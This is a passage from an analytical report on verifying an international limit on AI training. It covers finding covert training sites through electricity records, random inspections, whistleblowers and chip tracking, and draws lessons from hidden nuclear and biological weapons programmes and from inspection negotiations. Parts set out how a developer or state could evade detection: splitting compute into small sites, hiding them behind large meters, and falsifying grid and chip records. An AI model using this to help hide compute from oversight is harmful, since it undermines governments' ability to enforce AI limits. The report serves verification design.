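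The number of sites is uncertain, because Parshall's estimate counts mainly the electricity used for lighting. If fans and air conditioning used as much as in an American model, there were only 1,200 to 1,700 sites, each two or three times as large as estimated. Comparing the flow on power lines with meter readings began only in 2015, after theft had been falling for three years, so it explains little of the early success.

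More importantly, the growers were stealing electricity. Comparing the power sent down a line with the readings on its meters reveals electricity that nobody is paying for, so it would miss a hidden AI site that paid its bills. To find a paying customer, a utility has to look for unusual demand, as some do. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers whose average use exceeded a threshold, which by 2023 was only about 3.8 kilowatts, according to court filings in a lawsuit over the practice. Parshall's plan would face fewer legal obstacles because it concentrates on businesses, which have less protection from searches than homes do under American law.

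Parshall also tested whether instruments on the grid could detect the rhythm of training, as chips alternate between heavy computing and exchanging data. They could in some tests, but false alarms would overwhelm a national system. One false alarm a day on each of America's roughly 200,000 local power lines would produce six million a month.

### How many inspections it would take

Electricity records are much less useful if a hidden site shares a meter with a large business. Parshall assumes that they would reveal nothing if the business used at least five times as much electricity as the site. About 235,000 American premises are large enough to hide a 16-chip site in this way. Inspectors would have to visit a random sample of them.

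Suppose there are *k* hidden sites among *N* possible hosts, and inspectors visit *n* of the hosts. Each hidden site has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of escaping a visit, so the chance that all of them escape is about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, inspectors need to bring this down to 0.05, which gives

*n* = *N* × (1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)).

If *k* is large, the number of inspections needed is close to 3*N*/*k*, so with ten times as many hidden sites, inspectors need about a tenth as many inspections. The table applies the formula to the 235,000 possible hosts, using Parshall's estimates of how many 16-chip sites a developer would need to finish each run within two years.

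| Size of training run (operations) | Hidden sites | Inspections over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 48,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 5,300 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 540 |

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which inspects American workplaces, makes about 30,000 visits a year. An inspectorate making a tenth as many visits could probably catch a run of 10²⁶ operations. A run ten times smaller would need nine times as many visits, so random inspection works best against the largest projects, which are also the most worrying.

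A developer who used larger sites would need fewer of them but would have less choice of where to put them. A site with 2,048 chips draws 3.3 megawatts, and fewer than a thousand American premises use enough electricity to hide it. Inspectors would need only about 660 visits over two years to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single site of that size. In practice they would not know what size to look for, and covering all sizes would take about 13,500 visits over two years for a run of 10²⁶.

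The results depend heavily on how many sites a developer needs. Parshall assumes 131 sites for a run of 10²⁶, while Rahman's figure is more than 4,700. Parshall used a revised version of Rahman's simulator and assumed faster connections and no limit on memory. With Rahman's number, the formula gives only about 150 inspections. Parshall's assumption is safer for planning because it makes the inspectors' job harder.

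Other assumptions favour the inspectors. The table's figures are based on inspectors always finding the hidden chips when they visit the right building. If they succeed only half the time, they need about twice as many visits. Parshall also assumes that electricity records would reveal the sites on smaller premises, but the simplest screening method Parshall tested, which looks for a lasting rise in a customer's monthly use, missed about a fifth of them. Allowing for this roughly doubles the number of visits again. With both problems, inspectors would need about 20,000 visits over two years for a run of 10²⁶, which is still feasible, but around 190,000 for a run of 10²⁵.

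### When the government is hiding the site

All these calculations depend on electricity data that inspectors can trust. Parshall limits the conclusion to the domestic case, where a government can rely on its own grid and meters. A government hiding its own programme can tell the electricity company what to report and decide which buildings foreign inspectors may enter. The calculations also leave out sites that generate their own power.

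A government can therefore use grid monitoring to enforce a rule against private developers in its own country. The United States could use it to look for unregistered American sites, but asking China's state grid company for records would reveal little about a secret Chinese programme. A treaty could require both countries to share electricity data, but each would need a way to check that the other's data were real.

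Satellites can be used without anyone's permission, which makes them much more useful against a foreign government. But they become unreliable for finding sites that draw less than about ten megawatts. A state could probably operate several sites with a few thousand chips each without foreign satellites identifying them, and Koopmanschap and Barten's figures suggest that the missing chips would be hard to notice in the world total.

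### People who know about the site

A single small site leaves little trace and employs few people who might talk, but a network of them needs people to install and repair equipment at every site. Parshall estimates that a 16-chip site needs about one repair visit a year, so one or two technicians could in theory look after 131 sites if they were close together. Rahman expects that a network of hundreds or thousands of sites would need a much larger team than a single data centre. Electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice something odd.

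As with a smuggler's repeated shipments, a small risk at each site adds up. If each site had a 1 per cent chance of being reported each year, a single site would have a 98 per cent chance of staying secret for two years, but a network of 131 sites would have only about a 7 per cent chance of keeping them all secret. If fear of punishment cut the yearly risk to 0.1 per cent, the network's chance would rise to 77 per cent. These percentages are illustrative and assume that the risk at each site is independent of the others. But they help to explain why Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups and much less effective against states.

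Inspecting one site could also turn up evidence linking it to the rest of the network, as MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* suggests. The paper concludes that a developer would be very unlikely to keep an illicit distributed training operation secret. That is probably right for a private company, which would also have to explain where tens or hundreds of millions of dollars had gone. It is less convincing for a government, which can pay from a secret budget and imprison people who talk. Rahman adds that some distributed runs can continue after losing a site, so inspectors should visit all the suspected sites at the same time.

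Intelligence agencies can recruit sources inside a foreign programme, as the CIA did in the Khan network, but they cannot count on having a source in the right place. Nobody outside the agencies can estimate how likely they are to succeed.

### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Because secret sites are hard to find, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips and their supply chain, and relying less on searches for hidden data centres. Distributed training lets many data centres act as one, so a rule about large buildings could miss the activity it is meant to control. Chips are more closely tied to that activity, and the few companies that make them are easier to monitor.

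Chip tracking would also make it easier to search for hidden sites. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, secret sites could contain only chips made before the treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that countries would then need to search for hidden computing power only once, when the agreement began. Without tracking, countries would have to keep searching because new chips could keep arriving at secret sites.

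Rahman rates a chip register with location checks as highly effective against private developers and moderately effective against states. The register is particularly useful against distributed training, which is inefficient and so needs more chips in total. But many chips already in use cannot support location checks, and they will keep working for years. Rahman also wants MIRI's treaty to limit the memory of unregistered clusters as well as their computing speed. Rahman estimates that this would force a developer to use about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, which would give inspectors and whistleblowers more chances to find a site.

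One researcher who works on MIRI's proposed treaty guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would still escape, for example because someone hid them before the agreement began. The guess is the researcher's own and assumes that governments cooperate. Epoch AI's central estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China is above the top of that range, although China could declare those chips if it joined the treaty.

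Even the low end of this guess, 10,000 chips, is a lot of computing power. Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s in one place could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in two years. At that rate, 10,000 could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶, which is 50 times the level at which the European Union requires safety evaluations and 500 times the limit in MIRI's draft. At the high end, 500,000 chips could complete a run of 2.5 × 10²⁸, but they would need about 500 megawatts and would be very hard to hide in one place. Chip tracking could therefore stop a secret programme from growing, but it probably could not stop a state that had hidden chips in advance from breaking a strict limit.

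The hidden stock should shrink as chips wear out, because the owner would struggle to replace them. But better training methods let the remaining chips do more. At the current threefold improvement a year, a stock that lost half its chips in two years could do the equivalent of four and a half times as much training as it could at the start. If a treaty also slowed research, so that methods improved by only 50 per cent a year as Rahman assumes, the surviving half would do about as much as the whole stock did originally.

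## Judging whether a state is hiding a programme

A search for undeclared sites usually produces fragments of evidence, such as a building with an oversized power supply or a story from an exile. Analysts then have to decide whether these indicate a covert programme. They have been doing this for nuclear and biological weapons since the Cold War, and have made serious mistakes, both missing real programmes and inferring ones that did not exist.

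| Programme | How long the state hid it | What first exposed it | What outsiders had believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | About 9 years, to 1991 | A defector, images and inspectors, after a lost war | No bomb before the late 1990s |
| Biopreparat, the Soviet biological programme | About 16 years, to 1989 | A defector | Some suspicion, but little idea of its size |
| Syria's reactor | About 6 years, to 2007 | Photographs from inside the building | An unexplained building in the desert |
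| Iran's centrifuge work and the Natanz plant | About 17 years, to 2002 | An exile group | Iran wanted a bomb, but most attention was on another site |
| Iran's Fordow plant | About 3 years, to 2009 | Western intelligence agencies | Iran would probably use secret sites |

### Iraq's enrichment programme

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors later visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, twice a year. They saw only what Iraq had declared, which occupied not much more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992).

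Elsewhere at Tuwaitha, Iraqi physicists began work in 1982 on enriching uranium with very large electromagnets. The United States had used this method in the 1940s and then dropped it for more efficient ones, so almost nobody was looking for it. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, call this oversight a major error by intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts. Both took part in the inspections that exposed the work.

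Iraq's nuclear programme employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. At full output, its main enrichment plant, at Tarmiya, could have made enough uranium for one or two bombs a year. Only eight of the 70 planned separators were running when the Gulf War began in January 1991, and nobody knows whether Iraqi engineers would have got the rest to work. Still, Iraq was much closer to a bomb than American analysts had thought two months earlier. According to the American commission's *Case Study* on Iraq, the analysts did not expect a bomb until the late 1990s because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme.

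The discovery began by luck, when an American plane diverted from another mission hit a building at Tarmiya with a few rockets. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out of it. When inspectors arrived in May 1991, after the war, the buildings were bare, but the site's huge electricity supply did not fit Iraq's claim that it made transformers there. During their visit, a defector fled Iraq and described working as an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic enrichment project. New images showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha and moving them around.

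The discs were parts of the magnets, and the inspectors tried to find them. On 23 June Iraqi guards kept the inspectors out of a military site, and when they got in three days later it was empty. On 28 June they arrived at another camp without notice. Guards stopped them again, but some of the team climbed a water tower and saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Colleagues drove round the camp and photographed the convoy. Iraqi security men shot at them, but the inspectors kept the film. In July Iraq declared three methods of enrichment and nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported.

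Iraq kept denying that it had tried to design a bomb. In September inspectors found the design records in central Baghdad. The next day they found personnel and purchasing files across the street from hotels that inspection teams had been using for months.

The inspectors in Iraq worked under unusually favourable conditions, because Iraq had just lost a war and the Security Council had given them the right to go anywhere. Before the war, the IAEA could have requested a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it had never done so in any country.

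### Biopreparat

The Soviet Politburo set up Biopreparat in 1973 and 1974, soon after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. From outside it looked like a network of civilian drug and biotechnology institutes. In *Nuclear Blindness*, Christopher Davis (1999) counts 52 sites with at least 50,000 staff, and perhaps 15,000 more people at military laboratories. Genuine civilian work never made up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any of the 52 sites.

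Western analysts had little evidence about Soviet biological weapons. In 1959 an American U-2 spy plane photographed the Soviet test island in the Aral Sea, and the CIA studied the photographs in 1965. According to Times Higher Education's *Will plague and pox be the weapons of choice in future?*, the CIA's analysts noticed what seemed to be housing downwind, and noted that they had heard little about biological weapons compared with nuclear and chemical ones. They suggested that the Soviet Union might have no offensive programme, but asked for more intelligence.

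After the United States gave up its own biological weapons in 1969, Western governments closed intelligence desks and let their experts retire. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government accused Moscow of breaking the convention, but some prominent American scientists found the meat story plausible, and a senior British official that year called the threat from biological weapons nebulous.

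Satellites were of limited use because a factory that grows anthrax can look much like one that makes vaccines, and the convention had no inspectors to check. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's main institutes, changed Western minds when he defected to Britain in October 1989. The United States and Britain protested privately the following May, and Soviet leaders debated how to maintain the cover-up, as documents in the National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show. British and American experts first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's former deputy head, defected in 1992.

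This took so long partly because most of the programme's 65,000 workers, any of whom could have informed on it, knew only part of what it was doing. At one institute with 4,200 staff, about 30 had clearance to know that the work was offensive. The rest were told that they were doing civilian research or building defences against an American programme, though one senior scientist thought that the work's purpose was obvious to anyone. Even two senior defectors did not reveal everything. In 1999, *Nuclear Blindness* still described the capability of the military laboratories, which Western experts had never been able to visit, as largely unknown.

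### Syria and Iran

In September 2007 Israel bombed a large square building in a remote Syrian valley near the Euphrates. American intelligence officials said the following April that it had been a nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help since about 2001. Syria had disguised the building's shape with extra walls, so satellite images alone had not established what it was. The most persuasive evidence was photographs taken inside, which showed a reactor core much like the one North Korea used to make plutonium.

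The American agencies had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel. This assessment was more careful than those they had written about Iraq five years earlier.

IAEA inspectors reached the site in June 2008, after Syria had cleared away the ruins and put up a new building. They still found particles of processed uranium, which Syria said had come from Israeli missiles. Syria did not let them back, and the agency took until May 2011 to conclude that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor.

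Iran had been working on centrifuges since 1985, with designs and parts from the Khan network. During the 1990s the US government suspected that Iran wanted a bomb, but worried mostly about the power reactor Russia was building at Bushehr. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. The group may have got this information from a foreign intelligence service, and American agencies seem to have known about the site already. IAEA inspectors saw the enrichment plant there in February 2003.

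Building the plant in secret may not have been a violation, because under the rules Iran then followed, a state did not have to report a new plant until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. The clearer breach was at a workshop in Tehran, where Iran had tested centrifuges with uranium without telling the IAEA. Iran denied the tests and renovated the workshop before it let inspectors take samples in August 2003. The samples still contained enriched uranium, and Iran admitted the tests that October.

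Iran then built a second enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Western agencies had been watching the site for some time when the American, British and French leaders announced it in September 2009. Iran had written to the IAEA about it four days earlier, apparently because it had realised the site had been discovered. American analysts had written in 2007 that Iran would probably make uranium for a weapon at secret sites rather than declared ones, which may be one reason they found Fordow before it was running.

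### The false alarm of 2002 and 2003

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies told policymakers that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb within the decade. They also said Iraq had biological weapons, mobile factories to make more, and probably up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. After the American-led invasion in March 2003, investigators from the Iraq Survey Group found that the nuclear programme had essentially ended in 1991. The group found no stockpile of biological weapons and no substantial stockpile of chemical weapons.

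*Case Study* traces much of the error to 1991, when analysts were surprised to learn that Iraq had fooled them. They were determined not to let it happen again. The commission thought it reasonable to suspect that Iraq still had weapons, but it blamed analysts for letting the suspicion harden until they were in effect asking for proof that Iraq had none.

The main nuclear evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Most of the agencies thought they were for centrifuges. But the tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, and were made of the same material. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story, and the commission said the analysts had built "a theory that almost could not be disproved".

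Nearly all the information on mobile biological factories came from a single Iraqi exile in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. Some intelligence officials had serious doubts about him before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations in February 2003, but nobody told Powell. His speech also used information from another source whom the agencies had officially discredited almost a year earlier. The president's daily intelligence briefings kept returning to the same subjects, so the claims seemed increasingly well confirmed even when the reports all came from one source.

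Two other inquiries published in 2004 reached similar conclusions. The US Senate's intelligence committee found that analysts had based new judgements on earlier ones without passing on the doubts about the earlier ones. In Britain, Lord Butler's review found that officials had relied on the intelligence more heavily than was justified. The American commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements, but its mandate did not cover how politicians used them.

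Better evidence was available. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programmes before defecting to Jordan in 1995. He told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. Western officials often quoted what he said about past production but seldom mentioned the destruction. The IAEA had also concluded that it had removed or destroyed all Iraq's means of making useful amounts of weapons material, according to a document published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. By March 2003 they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme and thought it unlikely that the tubes were for centrifuges, and both findings proved correct.

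### Which evidence mattered most

Insiders did most to expose Biopreparat and helped a great deal in Iraq in 1991, but an exile, Curveball, also caused one of the worst errors of 2002. The Iraqi engineer was not necessarily more believable than Curveball, but inspectors could compare the engineer's story with the power supply at Tarmiya and then photograph the magnets, while nobody confirmed Curveball's story before the war. Defectors are therefore most useful for telling inspectors where to look.

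Purchases are easy to misread, as the tubes were. Iraq's electromagnetic programme used vacuum parts and electronics that any laboratory could buy. Purchases are stronger evidence when the item fits only one purpose, such as the machines in Iraq that came with special fittings for making centrifuge rotors. The quantity can also reveal a programme. UN inspectors learned from suppliers that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted making biological weapons.

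Satellite and aircraft images are good at showing that something has moved or changed, but analysts often have to guess what it is. During the Gulf War, they thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge plant or missile factory, but it was neither.

Samples are the hardest evidence to explain away. Uranium dust remained at a site in Tehran after a renovation, and at a site in Syria after an air strike and bulldozing. But inspectors need access to collect samples, and Syria granted it only once.

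Inspectors were rarely the first to suspect a hidden site. In each of these cases, the lead came from an intelligence agency, a defector or an exile group. Inspectors mainly contributed proof that other governments would accept, since an intelligence agency often cannot publish what it knows and its country may have a stake in the finding. In 2003, inspectors also provided the most reliable evidence that a state was not hiding a programme.

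### The record of nuclear verification

A few dramatic cases could give a misleading picture, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) surveys the whole history of checking nuclear agreements. The results depend heavily on what inspectors had the right to do.

The older IAEA safeguards concentrated on declared sites and worked well there. As far as anyone knows, no state has tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a site under these safeguards. But they repeatedly failed to detect undeclared sites. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while subject to the safeguards. Baker explains that the negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report any secret plants, and thought governments would never accept inspectors with the right to go almost anywhere.

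The strongest system of each type has had no known major failure. One is the IAEA's safeguards with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to many more places. Another is the inspections and satellites that the United States and Russia used to check each other's missiles. The third is a worldwide network of about 300 sensor stations for detecting nuclear tests, which detected all six of North Korea's.

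These systems have faced few serious attempts to cheat. No state is known to have built a secret enrichment plant or reactor while the Additional Protocol applied to it. The protocol may deter cheating, or states planning to cheat may not have signed it. The American and Russian inspectors visited only declared sites and left the search for secret ones to satellites and spies. The one serious accusation of secret cheating in that record concerned a Russian missile and came 26 years after the treaty took effect.

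Baker credits the protocol with one success, in Iran, where inspectors followed up tips and found uranium particles at three undeclared sites. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that these sites had been part of a programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s. The samples therefore revealed the work more than 15 years late, and they give little evidence of how quickly inspectors would catch a new programme.

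The agency still relies on national intelligence services for most of its leads and can take years to clear a country. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 states that had accepted both kinds of safeguards.

Any such record also leaves out undiscovered programmes. Baker thinks there are probably few, because a state that builds a bomb usually wants its enemies to know, and because new governments often reveal what old ones did. South Africa, for example, announced in 1993 that it had built six nuclear weapons and taken them apart. But a state that gave up halfway, or that wanted only the ability to build a bomb quickly, would have less reason to tell anyone. As with chip smuggling, nobody can tell what share of secret programmes the authorities catch.

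### How much a warning sign is worth

An example with invented figures makes the mistake of 2002 easier to see. Suppose 5 per cent of suspected states are cheating, and a certain warning sign, such as an odd purchase, appears in 80 per cent of the cheaters and 10 per cent of the innocent states.

In 1,000 such cases, 50 states would be cheating, and 40 of them would show the sign. Of the 950 innocent states, 95 would show it too. Only 40 of the 135 states with the sign would therefore be cheating, or about 30 per cent. The sign is eight times as common among cheaters, but there are so many more innocent states that most alarms are false.

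Suppose a second sign has the same rates and appears independently of the first. Then 32 of the 40 cheaters would show both signs, but only nine or ten of the 95 innocent states would. A state with both signs is therefore about 77 per cent likely to be cheating.

This holds only if the second sign is independent of the first. If two agencies report the same informant's story, the second report appears whenever the first does, and the chance stays at 30 per cent. Partial overlap also weakens the evidence. If the second report appeared for 90 per cent of the cheaters that had shown the first sign, but also for half of the innocent states that had shown it, the chance would rise only to 43 per cent. The repeated reports in the president's daily briefings were of this kind.

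The result also depends on what the analyst believed at the start.

| Belief before any sign | After one sign | After two independent signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 39% |
| 5% | 30% | 77% |
| 50% | 89% | 98% |

Baker cites a count of seven states that have pursued nuclear weapons while non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty has more than 180 such members, so around 4 per cent would be a reasonable starting probability for an ordinary member. Iraq's history justified starting much higher in 2002. But an analyst who starts at 50 per cent needs only one ambiguous purchase to feel almost certain, and so must judge especially carefully how ambiguous that purchase is.

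The tubes were much weaker evidence than the sign in the example. A state making rockets would want tubes of exactly that size, so the purchase was at least as likely if Iraq was innocent as if it was guilty. Iraq's denials weren't evidence either way, because guilty and innocent states both deny having a programme.

Finding no sign is also informative if someone has looked properly. In the example, a state without the first sign has about a 1 per cent chance of cheating. Analysts in 2002 ignored this information when they treated missing evidence as proof of good concealment. In 1990, they had given too much weight to the lack of evidence, because they had not been looking for the method that Iraq was using.

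### What carries over to AI

A state can design and assemble a nuclear bomb in small laboratories, which makes that work almost impossible to detect. Inspectors therefore concentrate on the production of uranium and plutonium, which usually needs large plants, as Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. For AI, inspectors could concentrate on large data centres, since nobody can yet train a leading model without a great deal of computing power.

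AI research is more like bomb design. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) judges that banned AI research would be harder to detect than past weapons programmes. Scher cites an estimate that developers could have invented about half of the new methods used in the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than a single server of eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world.

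A secret laboratory would eventually have to move from small experiments to large ones, because many ideas that work on a few chips fail on many, and some of the most important advances help much more in large training runs. If it ran the large experiments in a declared data centre, inspectors reviewing the training code might notice an unpublished method. If it ran them in a secret one, it would need many more chips than before and would be easier to find.

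Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be the most effective way to find covert projects. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance AI, which is few enough for an agency to notice if a group of them stopped publishing and moved to the same town. But Biopreparat kept its secret for about 16 years with far more staff than an AI project would need. AI companies are also working to automate their research. If they succeed, a covert project might need hardly any researchers, which would largely remove the source of evidence that worked best in the weapons cases.

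AI computing leaves no physical trace comparable to uranium dust. An inspector who reaches a building after the owner has removed the servers may find heavy cabling and a large cooling system, but nothing to show what the chips were computing. Customs records and suppliers' files may help more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so the suppliers of those components could reveal a hidden site.

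Some researchers are optimistic about detecting large covert projects. Rodriguez and Cox describe Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China in which each could check the other's AI development. They say that about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the declared ones. The team behind the plan thinks it very likely that other countries would detect a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. But *Additional research for Plan A* says that the team's members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

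The optimists are probably right about projects of that size. Half a million chips would need an enormous power supply, thousands of deliveries and a large budget, so a rival government would have several independent chances to notice the project. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect a combination of independent methods to find more than any single method. The 1 per cent of chips outside large data centres matters more for smaller projects. If it is spread like the rest of the world's AI chips, it amounts to about 200,000 chips, and a research group could do a great deal with a small fraction of that.

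Some of the methods are also less independent than they look. For example, the government that controls the electricity records may also supply the list of registered chips, and it could falsify both so that they match.

Detection may also be too slow. Parshall aims to find hidden AI sites within two years, partly because what secret computing produces loses value quickly as the technology advances. Of the five programmes in the first table, Fordow stayed secret for the shortest time, about three years, and the others stayed secret for six to 17 years. If a covert AI project stayed secret as long as Iraq's enrichment work did, other countries might learn of it only after its models had been in use for years.

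Analysts could also accuse an innocent country. Two governments that signed an AI agreement out of mutual fear would each start out strongly suspicious of the other, much as American analysts were of Iraq. If one then found that 50,000 of the other's chips were missing, it might take this as proof of a secret data centre, even if the only causes were bad records and scrapped servers. The two sides could reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand on how an innocent owner would account for missing chips.

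## Getting inspectors in without giving secrets away

A government that others wrongly suspect of running a secret data centre could clear itself by letting them inspect the suspected site. Innocent governments often refuse, because inspectors can learn much more than what they came to check.

### Why innocent states refuse

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is the difficulty of monitoring a state without exposing its weaknesses. In their model, one state might arm itself and another wants to be sure that it isn't doing so. For an agreement to last, monitoring must be good enough to deter the first state from cheating, but reveal so little about its weaknesses that the second gains more from keeping the agreement than from exploiting what it has learned.

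More access raises the chance of detecting a violation but also puts more secrets at risk, so an agreement must allow enough access to deter cheating but no more than the inspected state can safely give. Suppose the monitoring state needs at least a 60 per cent chance of detection, but the most access the inspected state can safely allow gives only 40 per cent. The two states then cannot reach an agreement, even if both would be better off without an arms race.

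The model implies that the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether the host was complying. They could keep adding inspectors until cheating would almost certainly be detected. This assumes that enough access always makes detection nearly certain, which is reasonable for missiles but less so for AI research that a few people can do on a single server.

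Britain faced this trade-off in the early 1930s. Its ministers opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because inspectors would have seen how far stocks of war material had fallen (the "bareness of the cupboard", as one minister put it), at a time when France was relying on a British promise to help defend it. The naval treaties of the same period needed no inspectors, because nobody could build a battleship unnoticed. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein obstructed visits to his palaces while the United States was trying to overthrow him and, according to Coe and Vaynman, had spies on the inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

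In the early 1980s the United States asked for "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in American factories. The treaty the two countries signed in 1987 gave inspectors much narrower access. At a missile plant, for example, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without learning the design of other missiles made there.

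Soviet leaders had by then decided that their generals' objections were more about hiding waste and incompetence than protecting military strength. Political change may help in other cases too. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026) summarises Vaynman's later argument that uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible.

### Which technologies are easiest to inspect

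Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain in *Dual Use Deception* why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Inspectors need closer access when military and civilian uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the armed forces and the economy use the technology widely. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies and found that agreements were hardest to reach when both conditions held, a combination they call the "dead zone".

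| Technology | Telling military from civilian use | How widely it is used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since 1970 | Easy | Narrowly | Several treaties |
| Warships | Easy | Widely | Treaties checked by national intelligence |
| Nuclear material | Hard | Narrowly | A treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Chemicals | Hard | Narrowly by armed forces, widely by industry | A treaty with inspections that protect trade secrets |
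| Biotechnology since 1953 | Hard | Widely | A treaty with no inspectorate |
| AI | Hard | Increasingly widely | Vaynman and Volpe expect controls to fail |

A technology can move from one group to another. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for space rockets and nuclear missiles, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and looked different from space rockets, and the superpowers agreed to limit them. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the agreement, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the change in the rockets. Both probably helped, since a satellite can identify a missile only if it looks different from a space rocket.

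By contrast, three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the 1980s both armies and companies depended on satellites. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that information disclosed during inspections could create "an unacceptable risk".

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone because military and civilian systems may differ only in their code. That is a strong argument against a treaty on military AI, but a limit on all large training runs would not require inspectors to tell military systems from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman point out that the powers of the 1920s could similarly have banned all motor vehicles. Such a ban would have been easier to check than a ban on military vehicles alone, but it might have cost the civilian economy too much. A limit on AI training would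 also become more expensive as AI grew more useful, and inspectors checking the size of a run could still see commercial or military secrets.

### Three inspections or seven

From 1958 to 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Western governments wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites.

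The Americans first asked for 20 inspections a year, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. They later asked for eight to ten, and President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). The official demand fell to seven in February 1963 (TIME, *World Test Ban Chronology*). That April the press reported a Western offer of about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year (Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*).

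According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev often said that three inspections were enough and that more would amount to spying. He also believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had already offered two to four. Dean said he had offered eight to ten, but he and the Soviet deputy foreign minister had spoken informally, without an interpreter.

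Science could not settle how many inspections were enough. The original American figures imply about 100 unidentified tremors a year. If inspectors chose among these at random, they would have the following chances of visiting the site of a secret test.

| Inspections a year | If there was one secret test | If there were ten (chance of visiting at least one) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 7 | 7% | 53% |
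| 20 | 20% | 90% |

Inspectors would improve these odds by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but they might visit the right area and still find nothing. There is no point in the table at which a ban suddenly becomes safe. Each government had to decide how much risk of cheating it could accept, given the risk of having no ban. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, thought that having no treaty was the greater risk. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing, which gave them a reason to say that no practical number of inspections would be enough.

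*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both inspection quotas, three and seven, as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. American negotiators had earlier resisted this idea. A U.S. government background paper from the talks, *Current Status Geneva Test Ban Negotiations*, rejects an inspection quota "based on a purely political decision".

Khrushchev had some reason to fear spying. President Eisenhower had seen inspection as a way to open Soviet society to "qualified observers". Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A telegram in the State Department's *Editorial Note* shows that he withdrew his offer of two or three inspections in July 1963. The three governments then banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor without inspectors, but underground testing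 continued for decades.

### Nuclear, chemical and biological inspections

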